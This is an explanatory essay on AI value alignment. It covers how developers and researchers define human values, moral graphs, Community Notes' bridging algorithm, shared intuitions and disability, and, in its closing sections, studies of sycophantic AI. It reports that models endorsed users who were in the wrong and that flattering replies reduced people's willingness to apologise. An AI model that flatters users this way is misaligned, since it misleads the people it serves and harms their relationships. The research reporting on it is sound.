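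Gabriel thinks that relying on interests avoids several of these problems. Most people accept that well-being includes things like health, security and social relationships. He proposes, as a rough limit, that AI should not act against human interests. But he does not think interests are enough, because they do not show how to treat people fairly when their interests conflict.

Gabriel prefers values partly because they can combine the other targets. Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, for instance, allows an AI to follow most instructions and refuse some. He also argues that developers need not settle whether values exist objectively, because in practice they can only align an AI with people's beliefs about value.

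Guiding an AI by values instead of interests changes what it is trying to do. An assistant may be right to refuse to help with a theft even if its reason has nothing to do with the thief's welfare. On this view, evidence about what is good for the user is only part of what the assistant needs to decide how to act.

### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that "what it morally ought to do" is too abstract for developers to apply. They suggest the narrower ideal of a good assistant and leave the exact standards for society to decide. They describe a good assistant as one that remains uncertain about what the user values and does not assume that a preference in one part of her life holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It may put her lasting values before her immediate request, but it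 lets those values change. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

An assistant with these standards would probably remind the man of his instruction and try to persuade him not to send the harsh email. If he insisted, it is less clear what the assistant should do, because his instruction is a reason to refuse but respect for his autonomy is a reason to let him decide.

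### What alignment researchers mean by values

Many researchers who say they are aligning AI with human values do not explain what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central topic. They then answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

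| What the papers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Treat principles as the basis of values | 9% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% |
| Do not say which people's values they mean | 91% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but scored only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, at 86%, with a score of 0.47. The choice of papers also affects the figures, because researchers who cite work on learning from comparisons will often use comparisons themselves.

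The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

### Thick models of value

Two people work late every evening and see little of their friends. One loves her work, and the other is afraid of what her colleagues will think if she leaves early. An AI that learned only from their choices would infer the same preference from both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that AI systems should use "thick models of value", which represent why people care about something as well as what they choose. The word "thick" comes from philosophers, who use it for concepts such as honesty that both describe an action and evaluate it.

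The "full stack" in the title includes the companies, markets and governments around an AI system, because a value can get lost as it passes through them. A user wants meaningful connection with her friends, but the platform counts her as a daily active user, its advertisers count the advertisements she sees, and investors look at quarterly revenue. With a better description of what she wanted from her friendships, the platform could less easily mistake compulsive scrolling for connection.

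Edelman and colleagues also think written principles are not enough. Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction does not specify which of these is helpful, so the assistant may choose differently from one conversation to the next.

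They propose four ways of giving values more structure without deciding which values people should have:

- A model could accept only certain kinds of things as values, for example by excluding goals such as getting rich that people pursue for the sake of something else.
- It could require a link to real life, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community actually follows and accepts it.
- It could test whether a proposed value remains useful across many people and situations, as honesty does.
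- It could ask whether a new value improves on an old one by correcting a mistake in it or by reconciling it with another value.

An assistant with such a model might ask a user who wants to "be healthy" what she cares about. If she wants energy and enjoys moving, a plan to optimise her blood tests would aim at the wrong goal. However, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Asking people for their reasons also does not guarantee true answers, since the woman who fears her colleagues may sincerely say that she loves her work.

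### The moral graph

Three of the researchers behind that proposal, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, had already tried out one such model in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants one that is open and one that suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy expresses a value.

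Each participant in their method starts with a question that a user might ask ChatGPT. The three questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviews the participant about what she would pay attention to when answering. If she replies with a slogan, the chatbot may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or when she has lived by it.

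The chatbot then writes a "values card" that she can edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. For example, people who first said the girl should follow the Bible ended up with considerations such as helping her consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

Next, GPT-4 writes stories about people who replace one value with another. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person in each became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what really mattered in the old one or balances it with something else that matters. If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context, such as advising someone in distress. These arrows make up the moral graph.

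To find the wisest value in a context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has arrows pointing to it. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. In a common version of PageRank, a value gets 1 point plus 0.85 times the score of the value that points to it:

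score of B = 1

score of A = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

score of D = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

A and D have one arrow each, so a simple count would rank them equally, while PageRank ranks D first. Ranking D first makes sense only if people who think D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B would also think D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this seemed to hold over one such step, but say it needs more research.

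They tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and about 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded ideological were just as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

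Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that values held by people with relevant experience ranked higher. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people voted, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value and one question.

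The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story. One could test this by writing equally persuasive stories about the opposite changes. If participants approved of those too, the arrows would show little about wisdom. The trial included only Americans, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. The trial's results therefore show that people liked the process, but not that the girl would get better advice.

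### What developers now write

Some developers already publish the standards they want their assistants to follow. Anthropic released a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that it revises from time to time. Both ask the model to treat a user's preferences differently in different situations:

| Treatment | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
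|---|---|---|
| Follow | Decisions about the user's own life, generally including legal activities that endanger only her | Her final decision, once the model has mentioned its concerns |
| Question | Ways of doing a task that the model thinks are mistaken | Requests that seem to conflict with her broader goals |
| Discount | Short-term impulses that work against her long-term interests, and reliance that she would not endorse on reflection | A wish for flattery or agreement, and emotional reliance that isolates her from others |

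Anthropic uses a user's informed preferences to judge whether her reliance on Claude is acceptable. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply the code. If she has said that she wants to improve her programming, Claude should take that into account. When a user turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to rely on. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and warns it against paternalism. It also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, which is close to role norms.

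OpenAI gives more of its guidance as specific rules with examples. It tells its models not to change factual answers to suit the user's opinion, and not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025 it added guidance on supporting users' relationships with other people.

Edelman and colleagues class constitutions and the Model Spec as values written in plain text, which they think share the weaknesses of the instruction to "be helpful". Anthropic's newer constitution, published after their paper, partly answers this criticism by explaining the reasons for its guidance at length. It still leaves Claude to judge how much weight to give a user's long-term good against her present request. These documents show only what the companies intend, not whether the models behave accordingly.

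### Who decides which values count

The main objection to this view is that an AI company writes most of its assistant's standards itself and applies them to millions of people at once. If the company has the wrong idea of a good life, the assistant may override many users who know better. By contrast, a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics answers to a profession, a licensing body and the courts, and the patient can ask another doctor. Gabriel treats the question of who should choose the values as one of the view's two great difficulties.

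Defenders can answer that no method avoids the choice. Gabriel points out that a developer who trains an AI on people's behaviour must decide whose behaviour to include. Edelman and colleagues add that even someone who only asks about preferences must decide what to ask. To find out whether a person values integrity, they have to ask about situations such as those where truth conflicts with kindness, and choosing those situations already requires an idea of what integrity is.

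That is true, but some choices give developers more power than others. If an assistant usually does what users ask, users can correct many of its mistakes by asking for something else. They have less chance to do so if it acts on its own opinion of their values.

The standards can limit this power by making respect for people's decisions part of the role, as medicine does. An assistant can then tell a user that it thinks she is making a mistake and help her anyway. This removes much of the objection where a decision affects only her, but not all of it, since a user who sincerely wants flattery still won't get it.

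Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI affects negotiate its standards, and some developers have begun to consult the public about their rules. Where people fail to agree, an AI could follow the norms they would agree to if they bargained. Where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, people could use different systems with different standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome.

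Both fallbacks bring back earlier problems. Working out what people would agree to means predicting their judgments in an imaginary situation, and the prediction may depend on how one describes the bargaining, just as a person's ideal preferences depend on how one idealises her. If users choose their own assistants, a lonely man may choose the one that flatters him most. His choice would then decide whether he gets the protection the standards were meant to give him.

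### Where preferences return as evidence

An assistant that respects a user's values still has to find out what they are, mostly from what she chooses, says and regrets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for values, so the assistant again has to decide which preferences to trust.

They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea psychologists call resource rationality. A choice that someone has thought about longer is then better evidence of what she values. Suppose the man's considered instructions match his values 90% of the time, his late-night choices match them only 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. An assistant that starts from even odds should then put the odds at 6 to 1 that the conciliatory email fits his values better.

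Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the same assumption will help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it makes it unlikely that a woman who eats cake hates cake and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. But the assumption is itself normative, and it can fail when people think for a long time and still choose badly. A woman with anorexia may spend hours planning her meals, and an assistant that gave most weight to her most considered choices would learn to help her eat less.

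## The view that widely shared reactions count most

Almost anyone who saw a woman with anorexia carefully planning her meals would think she was harming herself. On this view, an AI should give such a reaction more weight than her own choices, even her considered ones.

The argument builds on Hausman and McPherson's point that different people's mistakes tend to cancel out. Someone may like or fear a thing because she is tired, has a false belief or grew up in an unusual home, but these causes vary from person to person. If a fisherman in Peru and a banker in Zurich both recoil from the same thing, it is more likely that the thing is bad for people than that both made the same mistake independently. Shared reactions are also harder to manipulate than individual ones. An assistant that can flatter a user into wanting more flattery can't easily change what people all over the world find painful.

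### Hume's joint verdict

David Hume made a similar argument about art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought some works please people because of how the human mind is built. When such a work fails to please someone, the fault usually lies with that person, just as a man with a fever is a bad judge of flavours. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion and envy cannot explain this lasting appeal, because they had changed many times in between.

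Hume's standard of taste, however, is the joint verdict of good judges rather than a count of everyone's reactions. He thought that a good judge needs good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of many works and freedom from prejudice, and that few people have all of these. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* distinguishes this verdict from the other standard in Hume's essay, the general rules of art, which he drew from what has pleased people in all countries and ages.

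Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show that good judges detect something real. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. People who judge what is good for others rarely get such clear confirmation.

It is also hard to tell who the good judges are. Hume calls this a question of fact, open to argument like any other, but one of his own examples shows the difficulty. He thought anyone who ranked John Bunyan, the author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as highly as the essayist Joseph Addison might as well say a molehill was as high as a mountain. Many later critics have preferred Bunyan. Hume's educated friends might well have agreed with him about Addison, but they had formed their tastes in the same circle,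 so their agreement would have added little support to his judgment.

Hume accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A man may love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and no standard can show he was wrong at any of these ages.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. Suppose 101 people independently judge which of two options is better for someone, and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average about 61 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

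| How the 101 people judge | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| Independently half the time; otherwise all copy one view that is right 60% of the time | 79% |
| Always copying one view that is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

The 79% is the average of 98% and 60%. Asking a million people would raise it only to 80%, so asking more people hardly helps when they copy one another. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

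People can copy one another without meaning to, for instance by reading the same newspapers or growing up with the same religion. Counting votes does not show whether people judged independently or whether they judge better than chance. Hume tries to meet both conditions. His judges are skilled enough to judge better than chance, and admirers of Homer from different countries and centuries are unlikely to share all their prejudices.

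### Dearnaley's evolved responses

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that an AI should learn how most people have evolved to respond to outcomes. He offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which he finds too loosely defined. His examples include liking flowers, seashores and temperatures around 24°C, and valuing honesty and fairness. Some of these responses serve people's own interests and those of their families, while others help people live together.

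These responses rank some outcomes and leave many others unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. They clearly rule out an AI killing everyone, but give almost no guidance on how a society should balance individual freedom against group unity. Dearnaley would have the AI follow shared responses where they exist. Where people differ, it could use any set of values that agreed with the clear rankings. Some shared responses may depend on circumstances. For example, people who grow up in a society under threat might consistently give more weight to unity.

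Dearnaley admits that many claims in evolutionary psychology are still plausible stories that nobody has tested well. He therefore defines what the AI should look for but does not show in detail what it would find.

A more serious difficulty is that natural selection favoured reactions that helped people leave descendants, whether or not they made people's lives go well. Even reactions that once did both may not do so now. A taste for sugar and fat helped hunter-gatherers survive, but today it contributes to diabetes and heart attacks. Dearnaley says evolutionary psychology cannot settle what an AI should do about this. He notes that societies usually let people do as they like when little is at stake, and turn to nagging and warning labels when more is. For serious mismatches, he would go back to asking what people would want if they knew more, though he would limit how far the AI extrapolates.

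Shared responses can also conflict within one person. The man who sent the harsh email wanted to keep his relationship with his sister and also wanted to get back at her, and both wishes are common enough to have evolved. A list of what most people want would include both without showing which should take priority. It also wouldn't help much with many of the questions people bring to an assistant, such as which of two decent jobs to take.

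### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people who agree about what others want must share normative assumptions. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong turns this agreement into an assumption that an AI could use. If someone goes red, shouts at you and punches you, nearly everyone will conclude that he is angry, and he will probably agree. Armstrong thinks this happens because people use similar mental machinery to understand one another and themselves. He therefore proposes treating one person's beliefs about what another wants and how rational she is as informative about her.

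Armstrong relies on agreement about what a particular person wants, which does not require everyone to want the same thing. Most people who heard about the email would say that the man was angry and did not want to lose his sister, even if they would never have sent one like it themselves. An AI could use their interpretation to help him without assuming he has the average person's preferences.

*Normative assumptions* describes how people decide what counts as an error. Someone who has just heard a high but irrelevant number will often offer more for a product, and Armstrong has never heard anyone defend this as a real preference. He then imagines that the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead. He expects a compliment would also raise the offer, but people would be less sure that this was a mistake. If the exchange were going to be broadcast, he would call the same behaviour perfectly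 rational. People seem to treat a change in behaviour as an error when its cause has nothing to do with anything they think a person could care about. Armstrong adds that different cultures would judge the unclear cases differently.

If there is an independent fact about what the man wants, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hundred people who interpret him using the same mental processes may all make the same mistake. But Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) denies that there is such a fact. He argues that saying someone has a preference is a way of interpreting him, and that an AI could predict people perfectly while treating them as fully rational, which "would not be wrong." If he is right, our shared way of interpreting people is part of what we mean by a preference. That would still leave open whether satisfying the preference is good for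 the person.

Armstrong also says in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that most people can roughly agree on what humans want "at least in typical environments". Agreement may therefore give little guidance about situations nobody has lived through, including some that AI may create.

### What people share across cultures

Large surveys provide some of the best evidence about shared sources of well-being. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener used answers from about 60,000 people in 123 countries to compare how well people's needs were met with how they rated their lives and feelings. The needs were food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and control over one's own life. In every major region, people whose needs were met reported higher well-being. Food and shelter mattered most for how people judged their lives overall,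 while social support and respect mattered most for whether they had felt good recently.

These results are better evidence about welfare than a survey of what people want, because Tay and Diener compared people's circumstances with reports of how their lives were going. But they could not tell from the survey what caused what. Happier people may find it easier to make friends, for example. People in different countries may also use the answer scales differently.

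People in different societies also share some moral judgments. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, 2019) searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 passages that treated one of these as morally good or bad, 961 treated it as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

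The agreement is striking, but it covers only behaviour that the researchers chose in advance. It also doesn't show what people do when the rules conflict, as when a judge must sentence her brother. Hume warned that people may agree on words but disagree about how to apply them. He noted that Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praised prudence, but Homer's Ulysses often lies without needing to, while Fénelon's hero would rather face great danger than lie.

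Disagreement is easier to see when people have to choose between good things. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million answers from an online game about whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. Across the world, players strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. The players chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. Their answers also concern who should live, and provide little evidence about what makes a life good for the person living it.

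### Rewarding agreement among people who usually disagree

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who would normally make different mistakes. Bridging-based ranking applies this idea by favouring items that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls this appeal "diverse approval". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a simple version that ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 20%, so it ranks below one with 60% in both.

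The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which was called Birdwatch when Twitter introduced it. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how Twitter chose which notes to publish. The algorithm predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

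A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The algorithm calculates everyone's position from the ratings alone, placing people who rate notes alike close together. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. This separates a note's general helpfulness from the support it gets because of a shared viewpoint. Twitter published a note if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40.

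Suppose 80 left-wing raters have position −1, 20 right-wing raters have position +1, the general level is 0.3 and nobody is especially lenient:

| Note | Helpful votes from the left | Helpful votes from the right | All helpful votes | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A gets more votes, but the algorithm publishes only note B. For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right, so most of its support comes from its position. The real algorithm also penalizes large numbers, and it penalizes a note's helpfulness five times as heavily as its position, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible.

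Bayes' rule shows why support from the other side counts for more. Suppose readers on both sides approve 80% of helpful notes. Left-wing readers also approve 80% of misleading notes that flatter the left, but right-wing readers approve only 20% of them. If a note flatters the left, approval from any number of left-wing readers leaves the odds that it is helpful unchanged, while each independent approval from a right-wing reader multiplies those odds by 4.

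Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in a survey of 7,387 users. People who saw a note chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen because at least 84% of raters found them helpful reduced agreement by only 22%. Democrats found the algorithm's notes more helpful than the baseline methods' notes by about 3 percentage points, and Republicans by about 10. In a second survey, of 15,935 users, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%.

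Published notes probably slow the spread of misleading posts too. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweets. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, but total reposts over a post's life were only 11.6% lower, because many people had shared it before the note arrived. However, one research team first found a 61% fall in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025).

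Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that in Meta's internal experiments, favouring comments with positive reactions from diverse users led to less polarising content and fewer views of bullying.

Bridging works only for disagreements that the algorithm represents. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a two-dimensional version of the algorithm to 212.9 million ratings. The first dimension was left against right, and they interpreted the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with many ratings that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided people least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but a one-dimensional system also cannot detect agreement between people who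 share the same politics but have opposite attitudes to institutions.

An AI developer could use bridging to give extra weight to responses that people with different politics all rate highly. This would reduce the reward for flattering one side's opinions, but not for flattery that people on both sides enjoy, such as telling a user that she was right in an argument with her husband.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

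Shared prejudice is an obvious problem for this view. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. An AI that learned from the first poll would have found overwhelming agreement against such marriages and might have advised many couples to separate. Players of the Moral Machine also tended to save athletic people over overweight people and executives over homeless people, preferences that few would defend if asked directly.

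Asking people in more countries and periods can expose a local prejudice, but not an error that all humans inherited from their common ancestors. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) compares the problem to taking a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection affected our values in a similar way, because it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right. If natural selection shaped everyone's values in this way, their agreement is no further evidence that those values are right.

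Some of these arguments challenge all moral values, while others challenge particular ones, such as selfishness, the wish for revenge, or the habit of valuing humans above other animals. Dale and Saad stress that philosophers disagree about whether any of the arguments succeed. Even so, an AI that combines people's preferences might respond to them by leaving out preferences that evolution seems to have distorted, or by giving less weight to people whose views depend on hostility towards outsiders. It might also change how it combines preferences, since our ideas of fairness evolved too.

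The arguments undermine some shared reactions more than others. Evolution explains why people dislike pain, but someone in agony can know that she feels terrible without trusting evolution. A fear of strangers, by contrast, is a prediction of danger, and our ancestors could have benefited from overestimating that danger.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. If a bad argument persuades one member, the others may reject it, and doing nothing is usually easier to correct than doing harm. They illustrate the proposal with three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to respond like people with different ethical theories. But copies of one model may share many errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between systems that different people had built in different ways.

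### What outsiders get wrong about disability

Disability is a good test of this view because fear of it is widespread and we can compare that fear with reports from people who live with a disability. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were. The staff saw these injuries at work and largely agreed with one another, but few of them knew what life was like years later.

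The survey reached only people who had survived and were willing to answer, so 92% may be too high. People may also report being well because they have lowered their standards. In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues reduced the second problem by asking people how they felt during the day instead of how they felt about life as a whole. For a week, 49 people receiving dialysis for kidney failure and 49 healthy people recorded their mood every couple of hours. The two groups' moods were about the same, although healthy people expected the patients to be much less happy.

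Other findings support part of the outsiders' reaction. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for years and found that those who became disabled reported a lasting fall in life satisfaction. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used British data and estimated that people recovered about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) surveyed people who had, or used to have, a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Those whose colostomy had been reversed said they would give up more years of life to avoid living with one than those who still had one. The former patients had lived both ways, as Mill required of his judges, though they may have misremembered what living with a colostomy was like.

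Outsiders therefore seem right that becoming disabled often makes life worse for a time, and sometimes permanently, but they seem to overestimate how bad it usually is. Part of the loss comes from poverty, inaccessible buildings and other people's attitudes. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability does not in itself make a person worse off, and that disabled people's testimony deserves more trust than outsiders' intuitions.

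In the majority calculation, the emergency staff are more like the 101 people who are each right 40% of the time than the 101 who are each right 60% of the time. Bridging would not correct their error, because people on the left and right can fear paralysis equally. An AI would have to give extra weight to people who know the condition from experience, as Hume gave extra weight to practised judges.

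### A person whose good differs from most people's

A reaction can be good evidence about the welfare of nearly everyone and still mislead an AI about the user it is talking to. Most people enjoy a surprise party, but an autistic woman who finds noise painful may hate hers. Dearnaley told a reader that he had not said what an AI should do if, for example, 2% to 4% of people had different values for genetic reasons.

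A sensible answer is to start from the shared reaction and let evidence about the person change it. Suppose 95% of people would be better off living with others than alone, so the odds that a new user would be are 19 to 1. She then says she is happier alone. If 10% of people who would do better with company say this, and 90% of people who would do better alone say it, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. A second independent sign of the same strength, such as her mood over several months, would shift the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of living alone, and an assistant that kept recommending flatmates would be ignoring good evidence.

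Developers can lose such evidence before it reaches the AI. In the 2022 version of Birdwatch, raters counted toward the final score only if their early ratings matched the provisional verdict at least 66% of the time. This and similar filters removed about half of the raters. They probably excluded careless and dishonest people, but anyone who sincerely and regularly disagreed with the majority could fail the test too. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study by Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to vote with the majority. The same problem could arise when researchers score an AI's advice against the majority verdict of an online community.

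### Whether shared aversions are firmer evidence than shared likings

People seem to agree more about what makes life bad than about what makes it good. Hunger, suffocation and severe pain are bad for almost anyone, while one person may love mountaineering and another gardening. Hume's examples of blameless differences all concern what people enjoy. Dearnaley's clearest example of a shared judgment is that an AI should not kill everyone.

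A widely shared aversion can be poor evidence of welfare. Opposition to marriage between Black and white people was widely shared, and so is the fear of paralysis. Evolution may even have favored fears that often give false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares them to smoke detectors, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy to run from a possible snake and loses the equivalent of 200 units if bitten. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 200, so the animal may run from nearly 200 sticks for every snake. Even if all its relatives run too, their agreement is weak evidence that there is a snake.

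Shared aversions therefore deserve the most weight when people have them during the experience itself. Almost everyone who is suffocating wants it to stop, and they don't later say that it felt fine. Shared likings deserve somewhat less weight, because a food or hobby that pleases most people may not please a particular user. An aversion to a life people have only imagined deserves even less, even when nearly everyone shares it. If an assistant adopted the emergency staff's view of spinal injury, it might encourage a newly paralysed man to refuse treatment, although most people who have lived with such an injury say they are glad to be alive.

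## Whether what users approve of is good for them

The emergency staff were judging a life they had never lived, but a user who gives an assistant's answer a thumbs-up has at least read it. Defenders of ratings think this makes her a good judge of whether the answer helped. To test this, researchers need a second measure of how well she is doing, and defenders can ask why that measure deserves more trust than her rating. Researchers have tried measures as different as a person's willingness to apologise and the price she paid for a television, and some are much easier to reject than others.

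### Advice about a quarrel

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, because a flattering answer is the obvious example of something a user might like without benefiting from it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

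The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they chatted about a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or did not. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

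| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got a sycophantic reply with people who got a critical one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a clear difference to these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

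People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. In a preprint of the same title, which covered the first and third experiments (1,604 people), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a quality difference of 9% in both.

Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to repair the conflict as a harm, but a defender of ratings need not agree that it harms the user. An apology may mainly benefit the person who receives it, and a woman who has spent years apologising to a domineering brother may be better off if an assistant persuades her to stop. The experiments also measured what people intended at the end of a session, not what later happened to their relationships.

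Some of the difference may come from the critical replies, which could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with an impartial one in 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so an impartial assistant may not be a neutral comparison either.

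Participants also frequently described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when it was only repeating their own views. This finding is harder for a defender to dismiss. Someone who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has a false belief about the thing she is rating, so her rating fails one of the conditions of the evidential view. This is true whether or not she ought to apologise.

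### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation may matter little if the user then talks to a friend who disagrees with her. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups each discussed personal matters every other day with a different assistant, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A fourth group used no assistant. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned what people said.

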